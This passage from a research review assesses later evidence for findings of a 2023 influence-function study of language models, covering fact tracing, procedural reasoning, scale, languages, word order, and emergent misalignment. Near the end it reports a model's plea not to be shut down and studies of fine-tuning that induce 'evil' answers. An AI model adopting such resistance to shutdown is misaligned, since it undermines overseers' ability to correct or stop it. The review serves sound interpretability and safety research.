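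For those 261 facts, at most 26% of the top ten sentences named both entities, and at most 35% did for a model trained on a different corpus. These rates are far above chance, since sentences naming both are a tiny fraction of the millions of candidates. But in the Wikipedia model's top ten under K-FAC, only 19% named both entities, while 66% named just one. A sentence that mentions Paris but not France can still make "Paris" a more likely answer, and such sentences are much more common. Some may also rank highly because of the scaling to length 1, which gives extra weight to a name in a very short text. About 22% of the top sentences were fragments without a finite verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23."

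*Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* found a similar gap in a model with 8 billion parameters, this time with a small intervention. For each of 5,415 facts, the researchers used several methods to pick ten sentences from 19.6 million in Wikipedia. On average, only 2.5 of these sentences stated a given fact. The researchers then trained the finished model for a single step on one of the chosen sentences and measured how much the probability of the correct answer rose.

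BM25 was better at finding sentences that state the fact, but TrackStar was better at finding sentences that raise the probability of the answer. Many of the influential texts reinforced the model's priors about common names or the type of answer a relation calls for. The gap may exist partly because another statement of a familiar fact changes the model little, as with the quotation from *Anna Karenina* in the 2023 study.

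The one-step test is a fair check on claims about the trained model, but it favours gradient methods because they estimate almost exactly the kind of change it measures. It can't show which texts the model originally learned the fact from.

The same experiments show that test results depend heavily on the number of candidates. When TRAK searched for a relevant sentence among about 300 distractors, its mean reciprocal rank (the average of one divided by the rank of the first correct sentence) was 0.401. When it searched all 19.6 million sentences, the score was 0.001, mainly because of the output that TRAK measured and the lack of scaling to length 1. This adds to the doubts about the 2023 study's accuracy check, which used a few hundred sequences.

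### Concentration and copying

Grosse and colleagues found that a few training sequences had far more influence than the rest, but that no single sequence accounted for a response and the models seldom copied. PBRF estimates can support the claim that weakening the model's fit to any one sequence would change little, but they can't show that the model would still produce the response if it had been trained without a whole group of similar sequences.

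In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) applied EK-FAC to two Cohere models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. For each model, they ranked 5 million pretraining documents of 512 tokens each by their estimated influence on the answers to 40 factual questions and 40 simple mathematical ones. The mathematical questions involved two-step arithmetic, the slope of a line through two points, or linear equations. To compare answers of different lengths, they divided each influence score by the negative log-probability of the whole answer.

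The top scores again followed a power law. Since these models and data came from a different developer, the pattern is probably not specific to Anthropic's models. But it could still result from EK-FAC, which both studies used.

Ruis and colleagues searched the top 500 documents for the answer to each question and found it more often for factual questions than for mathematical ones. They found answers to 55% of the factual questions with the smaller model and 30% with the larger one, whose questions were more obscure. For the mathematical questions, they found complete answers only twice with the smaller model and never with the larger one. Absence from the sample doesn't fully explain this, because a search of part of it found answers to individual steps for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, in documents that ranked below the top 500.

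The influential documents for mathematical questions often showed how to do the calculation. Documents with code or equations for finding a slope appeared in the top 100 for 16 of the 20 slope questions with the smaller model and for all 20 with the larger one. A document that influenced the answer to one slope question also tended to influence the others, while the influence scores for different factual questions were mostly uncorrelated. Ruis and colleagues repeated the analysis with similar-looking questions that gave the answer in the prompt, and mostly found no such correlation. They conclude that the models apply procedures learned from many documents rather than retrieve stored answers.

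This conclusion agrees with the 2023 study's argument against copying and shares its weakness. A line such as "7 − 4 = 3" may be missing from the top 500 because the model has already memorized it. The model has more left to learn about rarer facts, which could partly explain why their answers appear near the top.

Ruis and colleagues themselves raise a different objection, that the documents most important for reasoning might be so rare that a sample of 2.5 billion tokens missed them. They consider this unlikely, because the top-ranked documents were clearly relevant and the questions involved only very basic arithmetic.

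They checked their method by retraining, but only for fine-tuning. They removed the most influential fine-tuning examples, fine-tuned the original model again with five seeds, and compared the effect with that of removing the same number of examples chosen at random or by gradient similarity. A larger effect means higher perplexity (worse prediction) in the first row and lower accuracy in the other two rows.

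| Model and fine-tuning data | Examples removed | Random | Gradient similarity | EK-FAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, Wikipedia text (perplexity) | 300 | 22.15 | 22.45 | 23.05 |
| 7 billion parameters, reading comprehension (accuracy) | 2,000 of 8,000 | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.38 |
| 7 billion parameters, multiple choice (accuracy) | 2,500 of 10,000 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.74 |

EK-FAC found examples that mattered in all three cases. In the second row, gradient similarity achieved most of the same effect, so the curvature correction added relatively little. The results support using influence scores to pick groups of fine-tuning examples, but they are weaker evidence for pretraining, which is far longer and gives the model many more chances to learn the same thing from other documents.

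An intervention on pretraining data would be a better test of the claim about procedures. Lee and colleagues came closest when they left out the worked examples of arithmetic, although the missing format may explain some of the effect. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) describes another intervention, in which training language models first on abstract algorithmic data helped them learn more from ordinary text, code or mathematics afterwards. Such data can evidently help a model without resembling the queries it later answers. But the data was artificial and used in a separate first stage, so the result doesn't test whether models learn to reason from the documents that Ruis and colleagues identified.

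### More abstract matches in larger models

The claim that influential sequences become more abstract with model size is based on comparing PBRF estimates across models. If the estimates are equally accurate at every size, they show that larger models respond to sequences that share the query's meaning as well as its words. To show that larger models also *learn* from more abstractly related text, researchers would have to train models of several sizes without that text and compare how much each model's performance drops.

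Nobody has done this at the relevant sizes, but some later results are consistent with the 2023 findings. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing* found that, as models grew from 154 million to 8 billion parameters and trained on more data, the texts that most influenced a model's prediction of a fact were increasingly the texts that state it. This is compatible with greater abstraction, because a text can share many words with a question without answering it. In both studies, larger models seem to rely less on overlapping words and more on what the text means. The later study used TrackStar, so the trend doesn't depend entirely on EK-FAC.

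The results from small models are mixed. As Sindlinger and colleagues increased the training data, K-FAC retrieved fewer sentences with reflexives and more with related structures, which they regard as consistent with the 2023 trend. But the reflexives it did retrieve were nearly always the same word as in the query (99.0% with the smallest training set and 96.3% with the largest). For negative polarity items, exact matches rose from 69.5% to 79.0%. These models have at most 356 million parameters, fewer than the smallest in the 2023 study, so they would not show a trend that appears only in larger models.

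Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Concept Influence* that the query itself pushes rankings towards surface similarity. The loss on a completion depends on every word in it, including words unrelated to the behaviour of interest. Suppose a user wants to know why a model flatters people and uses one flattering reply about a poem as the query. A training text about poetry can reduce the loss on that reply without making the model more likely to flatter.

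Their alternative is to replace the loss with a measure of the concept. Let a(x, θ) be the network's activations at one layer for an input x, and let v be a direction in those activations that represents the concept. One can find such a direction with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the activations. The strength of the concept is vᵀa(x, θ), and removing a training example z changes it by about

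(1/N) ∇(vᵀa(x, θˢ))ᵀ (G + λI)⁻¹ ∇L(z, θˢ).

A negative value means that z strengthened the concept. The response function is the same as before, and only the measured behaviour has changed. The calculation takes 1,170 seconds for 1,000 training examples, compared with 1,161 for an ordinary influence estimate.

This argument makes the 2023 trend harder to interpret. The training examples ranked most influential for a smaller model may match the completion's words because the model has learned little about the concept, or because most of its remaining loss on the completion comes from ordinary wording. Comparing the rankings for a concept across model sizes would help distinguish these explanations.

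### Languages and layers

The evidence that influence crosses languages more in larger models came from two English queries and their translations. It supports a claim about how each trained model responds. Testing whether the models learned something in English and used it in Korean would require training them without the English texts and measuring their performance in Korean.

Ruis and colleagues noticed that documents containing the answers to English factual questions were often in other languages, such as Spanish or Portuguese. They observed influence across languages independently and in different models, though they also used EK-FAC. Their observation doesn't show that the effect grows with model size.

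The differences between layers are even harder to interpret, because each layer's score relies on EK-FAC's assumption that layers don't interact. One could test the claim that the middle layers generalize most abstractly by training only the lower, middle or upper layers on the same new texts and checking which version generalizes best to reworded or translated questions. None of the later experiments restricted training this way.

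### Word order

The word-order finding has the best independent support, since researchers can test it by training a model on new facts and asking about them. In *The Reversal Curse* (2023), Berglund and colleagues fine-tuned language models on invented facts that gave a name first and a description second. The models then failed to produce the name when given the description, and gave the correct name no higher a probability than a random one.

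This result is almost exactly what the influence estimates predicted for the invented president Zorald Pfaff, and the test doesn't use influence scores. The test also addresses the worry that full training might generalize in nonlinear ways that a local estimate can't capture. That didn't happen, at least in these fine-tuning runs. The experiment confirms the failure but not the explanation that Grosse and colleagues proposed for it.

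### Role-playing and statements about shutdown

Grosse and colleagues concluded that the model's plea not to be shut down imitated stories and articles about AI. The estimates support the claim that such texts make the plea more likely in the trained model. The later experiments don't show whether a model pretrained on a corpus without those texts would still make the plea.

Kowal and colleagues ran the closest equivalent experiment for fine-tuning. They studied *emergent misalignment*, in which training a model on a narrow set of bad examples makes it behave badly in unrelated situations. Each of their four datasets was half harmless examples and half bad ones of a single kind: insecure code, bad medical advice, extreme opinions or wrong solutions to math problems. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, an open language model, on each dataset and had another language model rate how "evil" its answers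 were. They then ranked the training examples by influence, removed the highest or the lowest, and fine-tuned again.

Removing the top-ranked examples substantially reduced the rating, and training only on the most influential examples increased it. In the paper's plots for Qwen, the concept-based method did best on all four datasets, though the abstract describes it only as comparable to ordinary influence functions. Two much faster approximations, which compare the model's activations with the concept's direction and need no parameter gradients, often did about as well as ordinary influence functions. The faster of the two took 57 seconds for 1,000 examples. A user who only wants to filter a dataset may therefore not need to compute the inverse Hessian.

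So attribution scores can identify data that gives a model a general disposition. But in these experiments, half of each dataset was bad and fine-tuning was short. In a pretraining corpus, by contrast, stories about computers that fear being switched off are a tiny part of the text, and a model might learn the same behaviour from human characters who fear death.

Kowal and colleagues also cite *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024), in which Li and colleagues found that large influence scores can correspond to negligible changes in a model's behaviour. A change in the log-probability of one plea is also a poor guide to whether the model would still resist shutdown using different wording. It would be better to start with a concept-based query for reluctance to be shut down, then retrain the model without the top-ranked texts.

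The table counts a finding as supported only if there is evidence for it beyond further EK-FAC scores.

| 2023 finding | Status | Deciding evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The top-ranked sequences are relevant to the query | Supported in part | With K-FAC, Sindlinger and colleagues recovered 30% to 86% for grammar. For facts, the best method reached at most 35%. |
| A few sequences have much more influence than the rest, but none dominates, and copying is rare | Untested | Ruis and colleagues found a similar pattern, but with the same estimator and without retraining on filtered pretraining data. |
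| Influential sequences are more abstract in larger models | Supported in part | *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* found a related trend with TrackStar. Results from small models are mixed. |
| Influence crosses languages more in larger models | Untested | Ruis and colleagues saw influence across languages, but did not test whether it grows with size. |
| Different layers matter for different kinds of query | Untested | A test would have to restrict training to some of the layers. |
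| Influence depends on the order of phrases | Supported | Berglund and colleagues found that models fail to reverse newly learned facts. |
| Statements about shutdown imitate stories and articles about AI | Untested | Kowal and colleagues changed a model's disposition by filtering fine-tuning data, but not pretraining data. |
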